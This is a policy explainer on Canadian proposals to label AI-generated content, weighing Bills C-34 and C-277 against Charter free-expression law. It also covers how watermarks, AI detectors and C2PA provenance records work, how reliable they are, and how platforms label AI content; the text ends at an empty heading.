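Labelling is one of many subjects the bill leaves for later. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counted 50 key decisions that the bill postpones, 19 of them for cabinet and 31 for a Commission that does not yet exist. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told MPs that the bill does not even specify which platforms it covers. The government has some reason to leave the technical method to regulations, because detection tools change quickly and a statute that named one would soon be out of date. But that does not prevent Parliament from deciding which kinds of fakes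 people most need to know about.

The House debated the bill for several days in October, then sent it to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Miller appeared on December 1. By December 5, one day of public testimony remained, and MediaPolicy.ca expected the committee to turn to amendments in the new year.

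Miller told the committee he was open to changes. MediaPolicy.ca was sceptical, observing that ministers always say this and rarely mean it, and the government has the majority to reject any changes it dislikes. The main disputes MediaPolicy.ca describes are over the age ban, the safety plans platforms must write, and the definition of hate. Labelling is not among them, so the labelling provisions may well pass largely unchanged.

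### Bill C-277, a narrower definition with wider duties

Michael Coteau, a Liberal MP, introduced the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-277* (2026) for first reading on May 6, 2026, a month before the government introduced its own bill. Private member's bills, which come from MPs outside cabinet, seldom become law. But this one, though only a few pages long, settles several points that the government's bill leaves to regulations.

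| | Bill C-34 | Bill C-277 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Realistic fake audio or images of people, objects, places or events, made with or without AI | Images, video or audio of an individual, made or edited with AI and intended to seem authentic |
| Who must act | Regulated social media services | Operators of almost any online platform or app, including streaming services |
| Finding it | No duty to search proactively for harmful content | A process to identify any deepfake shared, including a way for users to report them |
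| Labelling | Synthetic content that meets criteria in future regulations | Reasonable steps to ensure that any deepfake is clearly identified |
| Removal | Some harmful content, under a 24-hour rule | Deepfakes that may cause significant harm, as soon as feasible |
| Penalties | Fines that could run to millions of dollars | Amounts left to regulations |

Coteau's definition is narrower because it covers only fakes that use AI and depict an individual. The bill would not cover a fake wildfire scene with nobody in it, or a fake made by hand in Photoshop, however much harm it does.

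It also depends on what the creator intended, while the government's definition depends on what viewers are likely to believe. Intention is difficult for a platform to judge. A teenager may post a convincing fake of a singer as a joke for friends, and a stranger may repost it as news. Arguably, only the stranger wants people to believe it. A platform can at least assess whether a picture would fool an ordinary viewer.

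The duties go much further than those in Bill C-34. The House of Commons text has no exclusion for private messages, and a platform would have to try to prevent people from sharing deepfakes that may cause "significant harm", which includes humiliation and damage to reputation. Victims of sexual deepfakes need this kind of prevention, and a label does not provide it. The duty is more troubling for political deepfakes because the bill has no exception for satire. A realistic satirical video of a minister might well damage the minister's reputation, which is often its purpose.

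The definition also leaves out knowledge and consent, although the bill's preamble is concerned with fakes made without them. If an actor licensed an AI double of herself for a commercial, she would still be appearing in a deepfake, and the platform would have to identify it as one. That may be right as a way to inform viewers, but it is harder to justify as a way to protect the actor, which is the bill's stated purpose.

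### Would a compulsory label limit free expression?

A labelling law requires people to say something, and courts read the guarantee of freedom of expression in section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms to include the freedom to stay silent. Section 1 allows reasonable limits on that freedom if the government can justify them.

The justice minister must prepare a Charter Statement for every government bill, explaining which rights it may affect. The Department of Justice Canada's statement for this bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), came out on October 19, 2026. It lists freedom of expression among the rights the bill engages and notes that courts interpret this freedom broadly, to cover almost any activity that conveys meaning except violence and threats of violence. A Charter Statement provides legal information and is not an opinion that the bill is constitutional, so it would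 not settle a court challenge.

Courts usually test a limit on a right in stages. The government must show that its aim is important, that the measure is rationally connected to that aim, and that it restricts the right no more than reasonably necessary. Then the court asks whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the right.

#### The tobacco cases

The Supreme Court of Canada has applied this test to compulsory labels on cigarette packages. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged a law that banned most of their advertising and made them print health warnings. The warnings did not name a source, and the companies were not allowed to add one. A majority of the court struck down the requirement because the government had not shown why the warnings needed to be anonymous. The judges did not object to health warnings in general, but a warning attributed to the government might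 have worked as well and would not have seemed to come from the company.

Parliament passed a new law, and this time the warnings could carry Health Canada's name. The warnings also grew to cover half of the package's main surfaces. In *JTI-Macdonald* (2007), the companies argued that this left too little room for their own message. The court agreed that the requirement limited their freedom of expression but unanimously upheld it. It found that larger warnings could reasonably be expected to work better, that smoking causes enormous harm, and that the companies lost little by having less space for their designs.

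#### Applying them to AI labels

These cases suggest that a compulsory AI label would limit free expression, but that the government could often justify the limit. Preventing deception is an important aim, and a short factual notice restricts expression much less than a ban. The notice would also cover a much smaller share of a post than the tobacco warnings cover of a package.

*RJR-MacDonald* also suggests the simple precaution of making clear whose statement a label is. "X's software detected signs of AI" is plainly a statement by the platform, while "AI-generated" on its own may look like the user's admission, even if the user disagrees. Bill C-34 would help by putting the legal duty on the platform rather than the user, but the label's wording would still matter.

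The comparison with tobacco has two weak points. Cigarette packaging is commercial speech, which courts protect less strongly than political speech, and a good deal of synthetic content is political. The tobacco warnings were also true on every package, because smoking causes cancer, whereas a detector can be wrong about a particular picture. If a platform labelled a genuine photograph of police violence "synthetic" because the government required it to label, it would be attaching a false statement to important political speech.

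Large fines make that mistake more likely. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned that platforms trying to avoid fines under Bill C-34 could suppress controversial but lawful expression, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026). A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal, but a platform that is penalized for missing fakes and not for mislabelling real photos will label too much. A quick way for users to contest a label would reduce the harm and make the law easier to defend.

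A duty to label realistic fakes, with a named source and a right of appeal, would probably survive a challenge. A duty to label every use of AI would be harder to justify, since the government would have to explain how labelling a photo that was only brightened protects anyone from deception. The removal duty in Bill C-277 would be even harder to justify, at least for political satire. Whether Bill C-34 would survive depends mostly on regulations that do not exist yet, because judges can't weigh the burden of a label before they know what it looks like, which posts it goes on and how often it is wrong.

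## How do hidden watermarks and AI detectors work, and how reliable are they?

A social network has to find synthetic content before it can label it. Its software can look for a hidden watermark that an AI system left in the content, or estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. Watermarks work very well on images if the company behind the image generator added them, but less well on text. Detectors that don't need a watermark can check any content, but they tend to raise more false alarms.

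### Images, audio and video

Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023, according to PPC Land, and later extended it to audio, video and text. The image version consists of two AI models. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes its pixels very slightly. The decoder examines any picture and scores how strongly it shows the encoder's pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain how Google trains the two together:

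1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. Software alters the picture as an ordinary user might, for instance by cropping, compressing or brightening it.
3. The decoder tries to tell the altered picture from pictures that have no mark.
4. The training software adjusts both models to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the encoder's changes too small for people to notice.

The decoder is trained on altered pictures, so it can usually still find the mark after someone crops or compresses a picture. Google counts a picture as marked if its score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the marked pictures but wrongly flags more unmarked ones. The detector can also give no answer when a score falls between the ranges for marked and unmarked pictures.

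Audio and video watermarks work similarly, with the signal in the sound's waveform or the video's frames, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

Google tested SynthID-O, the version it offers to other companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, the decoder found 99.98% of the marked ones. When the researchers applied each edit at its harshest setting, it found 99.72%. The corresponding rates for the best of the seven rival watermarks were about 91% and 83%. In a separate test, people looked for visible flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without each watermark, and SynthID-O added the fewest.

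These results are excellent, but Google was testing its own product against everyday edits. Someone who wants to remove a watermark will try harder. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. The figures also apply only to images, so audio and video watermarks may not do as well.

#### How widely companies use it

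Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content with its SynthID watermark by May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later, along with 60,000 years' worth of audio. gen-ai.news reported that the total was over 180 billion by October 2026. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI uses the watermark alongside C2PA metadata because screenshots and file conversions can destroy the metadata. SynthID's encoder works on a finished picture, so companies can add it to any image generator without rebuilding the generator.

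We can't tell from Google's total what share of all AI-generated images carry a mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that the makers of many of the tools used to create the AI images online have little reason to add one.

#### What a mark can tell a platform

A watermark shows that a particular company's AI was used to make or edit a picture, but not whether the picture is deceptive. If the condo seller's app adds SynthID to everything it edits, the detector will find the mark whether the app added a sofa or hid a water stain. Watermarks therefore suit the broader of the government's two aims, telling people whenever AI was involved.

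Watermarks are less suited to Bill C-34's test of realism. A watermark check would miss a convincing fake made by hand in Photoshop, but it could flag the minister's unrealistic video of the CN Tower taking off. A platform would still need a way to judge which watermarked images could fool people.

A watermark can also contain a hidden number. SynthID-O can hold 136 bits, and 33 bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Google's researchers describe using this space to distinguish between AI models and the companies that use SynthID, but a developer could also use it to identify individual customers. A law that required watermarks could address the government's privacy concern by limiting what companies may put in them.

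### Text

Text watermarks influence which words the AI system chooses, because software can't change a word slightly without anyone noticing, as it can a pixel. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the watermark changes this draw.

#### The green list

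*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple way to watermark text. Before the model chooses each word, software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green words so that the model chooses them more often. The lists change from word to word, so a reader sees nothing odd. Anyone who knows the method and its secret key can recreate the lists and count the green words without the model.

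A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green words only as often as chance would predict. The detector measures how far the text departs from chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green words in the text, T is the total number of words, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green words above the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance.

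If a text has 200 words and the green list contains half the vocabulary, then T = 200 and γ = 0.5. Without a watermark, the text would contain 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If it contains 140, then z = 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

If someone rewrites parts of the text and only 115 green words remain, the score drops to 15 / 7.1, or about 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 would score at least that high, so this is weak evidence of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a threshold of 4, which only about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed. A 200-word text needs at least 129 green words to exceed it.

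Short excerpts are also harder to detect. An unedited 50-word excerpt in which 70% of the words are green, the same share as in the original text, scores only 2.8, which is too low for the detector to flag.

Software could also forbid red words altogether, which would make a passage of just 16 tokens detectable, but sometimes a red word is the only right one. The gentler method lets the model use that word, which weakens the watermark wherever the wording is predictable.

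#### SynthID's tournament

Google's text watermark replaces the two lists with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The model draws eight candidates for the next word, possibly with repeats. Software combines the four preceding tokens with a secret key to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. The candidates then compete in pairs, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Four candidates advance to the second round and two to the third, whose winner becomes the next word.

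To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the scores and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. The researchers generally used 30 rounds instead of three, which gives the detector more evidence from each word.

The tournament's main advantage over the green list is better writing. The green list makes certain words more likely whether or not the model had given them a high probability. In the tournament, every candidate is drawn from the model's own predictions, and a word with a very high probability will fill several of the eight places. Averaged over all possible random scores, each word keeps exactly the chance of selection the model gave it. Google tested this on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, half of them watermarked, and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

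SynthID has the same trouble with predictable wording. Android Authority cites an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so SynthID can't influence the word choice. Computer code often has few possible next words too.

### Are text watermarks too immature to rely on?

Many experts consider text watermarks "insufficiently mature for reliable use", according to the discussion paper, but companies have started using them on a large scale. Google had put its text watermark into Gemini by 2024. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID's text watermark worldwide on supported Claude models, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). OpenAI is introducing its own system, textGrain, in ChatGPT for eligible users in the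 European Union, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Business customers who use OpenAI's models through their own software can opt in anywhere.

Watermark coverage in Canada is therefore uneven. If one person asks a new Claude model for a fake product review and another asks ChatGPT, probably only Claude's review will have a watermark.

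OpenAI's published results show that its detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It catches only 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words, which is roughly as much editing as a careful student might do before handing in an essay.

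The 1% target for false alarms is also too high to justify accusing anyone. A college that checked 5,000 essays its students had written themselves could expect about 50 false alarms. 200 tokens is around 150 English words, longer than many product reviews.

Even a correct detector result can mislead readers about who wrote a text. Anthropic warned that the detector may flag text that a person wrote if Claude proofread, formatted or translated it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It also warned that heavy rewriting can leave too little of the mark to detect. The journalist in the discussion paper drafts an article with AI and then rewrites most of it, so her article may pass as unmarked. If a colleague writes every word of an article himself and has Claude translate it into French, his may be flagged.

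The government's claim is right for the use it cares most about, finding out whether a particular review or news story came from AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* similarly calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". But the claim is too broad to justify leaving text out of any future rules. Watermarks can already identify many long passages copied unchanged from a chatbot, and a spammer who posts thousands of articles may not bother to rewrite them. Dathathri and colleagues at Google found that SynthID performed consistently across languages, so watermarks would also work in both official languages if those results carry over. A sensible rule might require watermarks in longer texts but forbid schools and employers to treat a positive result as proof of cheating.

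### Detectors that look for no watermark

Some detectors work without help from the AI system's developer. Engineers can train a detector on large numbers of human and AI examples to tell them apart, or have it measure statistical features such as how predictable the wording is. These detectors can check content from any source, including AI systems that don't add watermarks.

These detectors also depend on differences between human and AI work that may shrink as AI systems improve, and better engineering may not fix that. Dathathri and colleagues describe text detectors of this kind as inconsistent, especially on material unlike their training examples and in languages they were not trained on. A detector trained mostly on English would probably do badly on Inuktitut. Text detectors may also wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers, which is a serious concern in a country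 with so many immigrants. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age.

#### Why a good detector can raise so many false alarms

Suppose a platform checks one million posts, of which 2% are AI-made. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That sounds like a very good detector.

| | AI-made | Not AI-made | Total |
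|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 9,800 | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 27,800 posts the software flags, 9,800 are not AI-made, so about 35% of the flags are wrong. Ordinary posts outnumber AI-made ones by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many errors. If AI had made 20% of the posts, the same software would find more AI-made posts and wrongly flag fewer ordinary ones, and only about 4% of its flags would be wrong.

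Catching more of the AI-made posts barely helps, since about 33% of the detector's flags would still be wrong even if it caught all 20,000. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% helps far more, cutting the share of wrong flags to about 5%. Google tested SynthID-O at that 0.1% rate, which is one reason a platform can trust a watermark more than a detector.

Regulations under Bill C-34 could account for this by capping the rate of false alarms, which would also discourage platforms from labelling too much to avoid fines. A platform could also use the detector's estimate only to select posts for human review, and label a post automatically only when it finds a watermark.

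A developer could check whether its system made something by keeping a copy of everything the system generates and searching for a match. For text, this would mean storing people's conversations with chatbots, which Dathathri and colleagues consider a privacy problem. For images, Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact numerical summary of each picture. They found that false matches increase as the collection grows, so they suggest combining the summaries with a watermark.

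### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their AI models for anyone to download and run. The Government of Canada notes that individuals, businesses, researchers and governments can all modify these models. This is a problem for any watermarking duty, because the developer no longer controls how the model makes pictures. SynthID adds its mark in a separate step after the picture is finished, and a person who runs an image model on a home computer can skip a step like this.

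Researchers have also trained language models to produce a watermark without a separate step. This would help when people use a downloaded model without changing it. But modifying the model may weaken the watermark, even by accident, so the developer can't promise that it will last.

A law could still cover many of the people who use these models. If a Toronto company builds a photo app on a downloaded model, the company is the deployer, and Parliament could require it to watermark the app's output. Parliament could also require developers to publish their models with watermarking on by default, and many users would leave it on. A duty that applied only to developers would be much weaker because it would not cover the app company.

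Such a duty would not stop a fraudster who runs a model privately to make a fake video of the prime minister. Watermarks could help the fraudster a little if viewers come to trust any video without one. OpenAI tells people who use its checking tool that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, since the mark may have degraded or another company's model may have made the file. Platforms would need to give the same warning, and should never present an unmarked picture as verified.

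### Who can run the detectors?

A hidden watermark is useless to people who can't check for it. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google opened its detection website to everyone in October 2026. Before then, only selected testers could use the website, although people could already check files through Google's Gemini chatbot. Text is still much harder to check.

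| Detector | What it can check | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Anyone |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI's images and supported audio | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | OpenAI's watermarked text | Researchers at first |
| Anthropic's detection service | Claude's watermarked content | Selected applicants |

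Google's detection website accepted text when it launched in 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*, but Google no longer lists text among the things the site can check. A newspaper editor in Winnipeg can now find out within minutes whether a wildfire photo came from Gemini or ChatGPT, but she has no comparable way to check a suspicious letter to the editor.

A platform that receives millions of uploads needs to connect a detector to its own systems rather than submit files one at a time through a website. OpenAI offers such a connection for images and audio but decides case by case who gets it. Companies have some reason to limit access, because wider access to a detector can also help people defeat the watermark. Such limits conflict with foreign laws that require free public detectors, and Canada would have to decide how much secrecy to allow.

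Regulators have another reason to insist on access. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to establish from the outside whether a Claude model's text had the watermark Anthropic said it had. A published test found the watermark in a smaller model that Desyatirikov had watermarked for comparison, but not in Claude under any of the first ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a pattern in the Claude model that was missing from two other models that Anthropic had not listed as watermarked. Desyatirikov still judged the result inconclusive, partly because Claude had refused 44% of the requests, some versions more often than others. In a later check, an unwatermarked model from another company showed a pattern just as strong.

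If a specialist can't settle the question without the secret key, a Canadian regulator probably couldn't either. A law requiring text watermarks would therefore have to give the regulator access to each company's detector, or the regulator would have to take the companies' word that they were complying.

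## How does provenance metadata work, and what does it reveal?

Provenance metadata can reveal much more about a picture than a hidden watermark can, including which camera took it and what an editor changed. Photo files have long carried such metadata, but anyone can rewrite it, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out. The C2PA standard, whose records are called Content Credentials, is meant to make such tampering detectable. The standard is now at version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

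### One photograph, from camera to website

Suppose a news photographer in British Columbia takes a picture of a helicopter over a wildfire, using a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera records a set of statements about the picture. In an example in the C2PA (2026) technical specification, these include details of the camera, its GPS location and a thumbnail (a small copy of the image).

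The camera ties these statements to this particular picture by adding the photo's hash to them. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from the data in a file. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and it is practically impossible to build a different file with the same hash.

A forger could still alter the photo, calculate a new hash and replace the old one, so the camera also signs the record. A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate the signature from a list that contains a hash of each statement. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to make a new one. If the forger replaces the photo's hash, the old signature fails the check, and he can't make a new one without the private key.

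Readers also need to know whose key it is. The record includes a certificate that names the key's holder. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for key holders, signs this certificate. Browsers use the same method to check that a banking website belongs to the bank. C2PA publishes a Trust List of authorities that meet its requirements. Because the list doesn't include every camera and app, checking software traces the certificate back to see whether it leads to a listed authority.

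Next the photographer opens the picture in an editing program, crops it and uses an AI tool to remove dust. C2PA recommends making a new record at significant moments, such as when she exports the finished picture, rather than after every step. The new record lists her edits, including the use of AI, and has a new hash and the software company's signature. The program normally keeps the camera's record too.

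When someone edits a photo, the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editing program therefore checks the original on import and stores the result in the edited photo's new provenance record (C2PA, 2025). Readers can still check the camera's signature, but without the original file, they have to trust the editing program's finding that the photo was intact when it was imported.

If the news website then shrinks the picture to fit phone screens, its software has to add a third record, or the hash check will fail again. Readers can click a "Cr" icon if the site displays one, or upload the file to a free verification page. Both show who signed the record, when, with which tool, and whether the record mentions AI.

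### What a valid record proves

The verification page can give several results, and they mean quite different things.

| Result | What you learn | What you still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The signer's certificate comes from a listed authority, and nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since | Whether the scene is true |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the protected parts since someone signed the file | Whether the scene is true, and perhaps who really signed |
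| No record found | Nothing | Where the file came from |

The signer is normally the company that made the camera or software, according to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft for an optional extension that can name a person. A trusted record for the helicopter photo therefore shows which companies made the camera and program that handled it. The companies don't vouch for information that a person typed in, which C2PA separates from the signer's own statements. If the photographer gave the wrong year for the fire, the record would still pass.

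A camera can also take a genuine photo of an AI-generated picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly addresses this by checking that the camera was pointed at a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat display, but it can't detect a staged scene.

Provenance records also have weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. The standard does not require tools to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

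The same researchers replaced the date on a signed picture without detection. They also changed the location recorded in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores GPS data in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. An unchanged image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A time-stamp from an independent service can keep a record valid after its certificate expires, but the C2PA standard only encourages software to add one.

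Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That is good advice for a disputed photo in court, where someone may have a strong motive to forge the record. The flaws matter much less for the condo seller's app, which only has to accurately record that AI added a sofa. The researchers consider the cryptography sound, and C2PA could fix some of the faults by making optional checks mandatory. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

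### When there is no record

You can't conclude anything from a missing record alone, because the camera may be old, the AI tool may never have made a record, or a website may have removed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

C2PA advises people to be cautious with files whose records are missing or invalid. This makes sense for invalid records, since someone may have tampered with the file, but being wary of every file without a record would cast suspicion on a great many ordinary family photos. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had certified only 54, from 31 companies, by mid-May 2026, although other products use the standard without certification.

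Records are easy to lose by accident. A screenshot is a new file containing only what was on the screen, so it doesn't include the record. Converting a photo to another format rewrites its data, so the old hash would no longer match even if the software copied the record across. Most websites and apps also remove the record when they process uploads, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

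To make a lost record recoverable, software can store a copy in an online database and add a watermark to the picture that refers to that copy. It can also calculate a fingerprint, a numerical summary of how the picture looks, which stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. If a platform later receives a screenshot, it can read the watermark or recalculate the fingerprint and search the database. C2PA calls a record recoverable in this way "durable". NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the American agency wrote with Canadian, Australian and British counterparts, particularly emphasizes durable records.

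Both methods can fail, as C2PA acknowledges. A more basic problem is that a link able to survive compression may also survive dishonest editing. If somebody paints extra flames into the helicopter photo, the watermark may still lead to the photographer's trusted record, which describes her original and not the doctored copy. The specification therefore forbids using such a match in place of the exact hash. A platform that recovers a record should show the original thumbnail, if there is one, so viewers can compare the pictures.

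Version 2.3 of the standard added support for plain text documents and live video, according to C2PA. For text, software hides the provenance record in a string of invisible characters. This could help newspapers sign their articles, but a retyped sentence won't contain those characters, so the method is no substitute for a text watermark.

### Proving that a real picture is real

News organizations also need to prove that their own material is real. Armstrong (2025), in *Building Trust in the AI Era*, a presentation on CBC/Radio-Canada's use of C2PA, mentions the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain because the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated. Labels on AI-generated content can't prevent that, but a signed original makes the denial harder to believe.

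CBC/Radio-Canada has worked on provenance metadata for several years. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, it and the BBC were the two broadcasters in a trial of certificates that let publishers sign their own content. AWS News Feed (2025) describes a system that CBC/Radio-Canada developed with Amazon's cloud business to add C2PA records to video. A special player checks the records as the video plays.

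Camera makers are also adopting C2PA. Leica sold the first consumer camera with it in October 2023. Canon has a verification system for newsrooms, which it tested with Reuters (Digital Camera World, *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*). Sony's verification service is now open to individual photographers (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*), though as of December 2026 it covers only still images. Google, OpenAI and TikTok also use the standard, and Adobe has built it into its editing software.

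Apple took a different approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains that the sensor signs the raw picture before any software can alter it, and the phone keeps the result as a "digital negative". If the owner later wants proof, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and add Apple's signature. The owner can edit the normal photo, but the reference version still shows what the sensor captured.

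Gregory, who works for the human rights group WITNESS, considers Apple's method the most reliable so far for showing that a photo depicts reality. His view carries weight because he has worked on such tools for more than a decade, although Apple briefed him before the launch. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers questioned whether a photo of a screen could fool the system. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for this.

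The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* presents provenance as a way for organizations to keep a verifiable record of what they put online. If a public agency such as the BC Wildfire Service signed every photo it released, a reporter could quickly check a picture attributed to it, like the fake helicopter image from 2026. This would work only if the reporter knew that the Service always signs its photos and could find a copy with the record intact.

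### Could a record expose the person who made it?

The privacy concern the Government of Canada left unresolved is most serious for people who have reason to hide. An activist who films police at a protest may not want them to learn where she stood or which phone she used. A source who leaks a memo could have a similar problem, since the standard also covers PDFs and common Office files. People in the picture could also be at risk. If a journalist blurs a witness's face, the camera's earlier record may still contain a thumbnail with the face visible.

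But activists are also among those who most need to prove that their pictures are real. Gregory and his colleagues began building secure camera tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing genuine footage from Syria as fake.

The standard protects privacy in two main ways. It does not require a person's name, because the signature normally belongs to a company and naming someone is a separate choice. It also allows redaction, so when the journalist edits the photo, her software can delete the location or the thumbnail from the camera's record. The new record has to note the deletion, so readers can see what kind of information is missing but not what it was. Software is not allowed to delete the list of edits or the hash, because readers need those to check the picture.

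Under these rules, provenance doesn't have to identify people, but the rules don't guarantee that a particular phone or app will protect anyone. C2PA "strongly encouraged" companies to let creators control what goes into a record, but does not require it, and the activist has to know about the GPS data before she can remove it. Each record also has a unique identifier, which an AI company could link to a customer's account, much like the hidden number in a watermark. Police with a court order could then trace a picture to a person the file doesn't name.

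Some of the security flaws result from attempts to protect privacy. The specification lets companies leave GPS data outside the hash so that people can remove it later, but this also lets a forger change it. It made revocation checks optional because an online check can reveal to the certificate authority that somebody is examining a particular signer's work. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that better designs could protect both privacy and security, for instance by letting software download a list of revoked certificates instead of checking each one online.

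Apple's system also suggests that proof and anonymity are compatible. All Reference Images carry the same Apple signature, and the verification doesn't use location data. But the photographer has to trust Apple, because the anonymity depends on its servers, as the developers InfoQ cites pointed out.

Durable records make the privacy problem harder. Today a source can remove a picture's metadata by taking a screenshot. With a durable record, the screenshot may still contain a watermark that leads to a copy of the metadata in a database, and deleting the location from the file doesn't delete it from that copy. The feature that preserves a record when a platform carelessly removes it could therefore expose someone who removed it on purpose. If Canada ever required durable records for AI-generated content, it could limit the stored copy to the fact that AI was involved and the name of the tool.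 Viewers would still learn how the picture was made, but the database wouldn't contain anyone's name or location.

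## Do labels reach people, and do they help people judge what they see?

A platform can read a hidden watermark or a C2PA record and still show its users no label. In tests in 2025 and 2026, the largest platforms regularly failed to label AI-generated posts, even though the testers used well-known tools and didn't try to hide the posts' origin. When people do see a label, they become somewhat less likely to believe the post, whether or not it is true.

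### What the platforms promise

Meta's labelling rules are looser for images than for video and audio. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta may require users to label realistic video and audio that they created or altered digitally, and may penalize those who don't. It has no such requirement for images. Unless the user discloses the use of AI, an image gets an "AI info" label only when Meta's systems find a signal, such as metadata, that AI generated it. If the signal shows only that AI modified the image, Meta puts the notice in a menu that viewers have to open.

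The fake wildfire pictures in British Columbia were still images, so someone who posted one on Facebook today without a label would not break this rule. The condo seller's furnished living room would probably get at most a notice in the menu.

YouTube's rule is closer to Bill C-34's test of realism. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI use that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or generates a realistic scene that never happened. They must also disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of a video. Beauty filters, lighting adjustments and a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world are exempt. YouTube can remove videos by creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use, or drop those creators from the programme that pays them.

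YouTube made its labels more prominent in May 2026, according to *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The label for realistic AI content now appears directly below an ordinary video and on top of a short one. YouTube also began labelling videos automatically when its systems detect significant realistic AI use. Creators can usually remove a label they consider wrong, but not if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is entirely AI-generated. Letting creators remove labels protects people who post genuine footage, but it also lets a dishonest creator remove a correct label, at least until someone at YouTube reviews the video.

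TikTok (2025) requires users to label realistic AI-generated content, and it uses C2PA metadata and its own detection software to look for content they haven't labelled. In November 2025 it said it would also add hidden watermarks, which only TikTok can read, to content made with its own AI tools. By then it had labelled 1.3 billion videos. According to C2PA, it had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026. These totals don't measure how many AI videos TikTok missed.

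### Do the labels appear?

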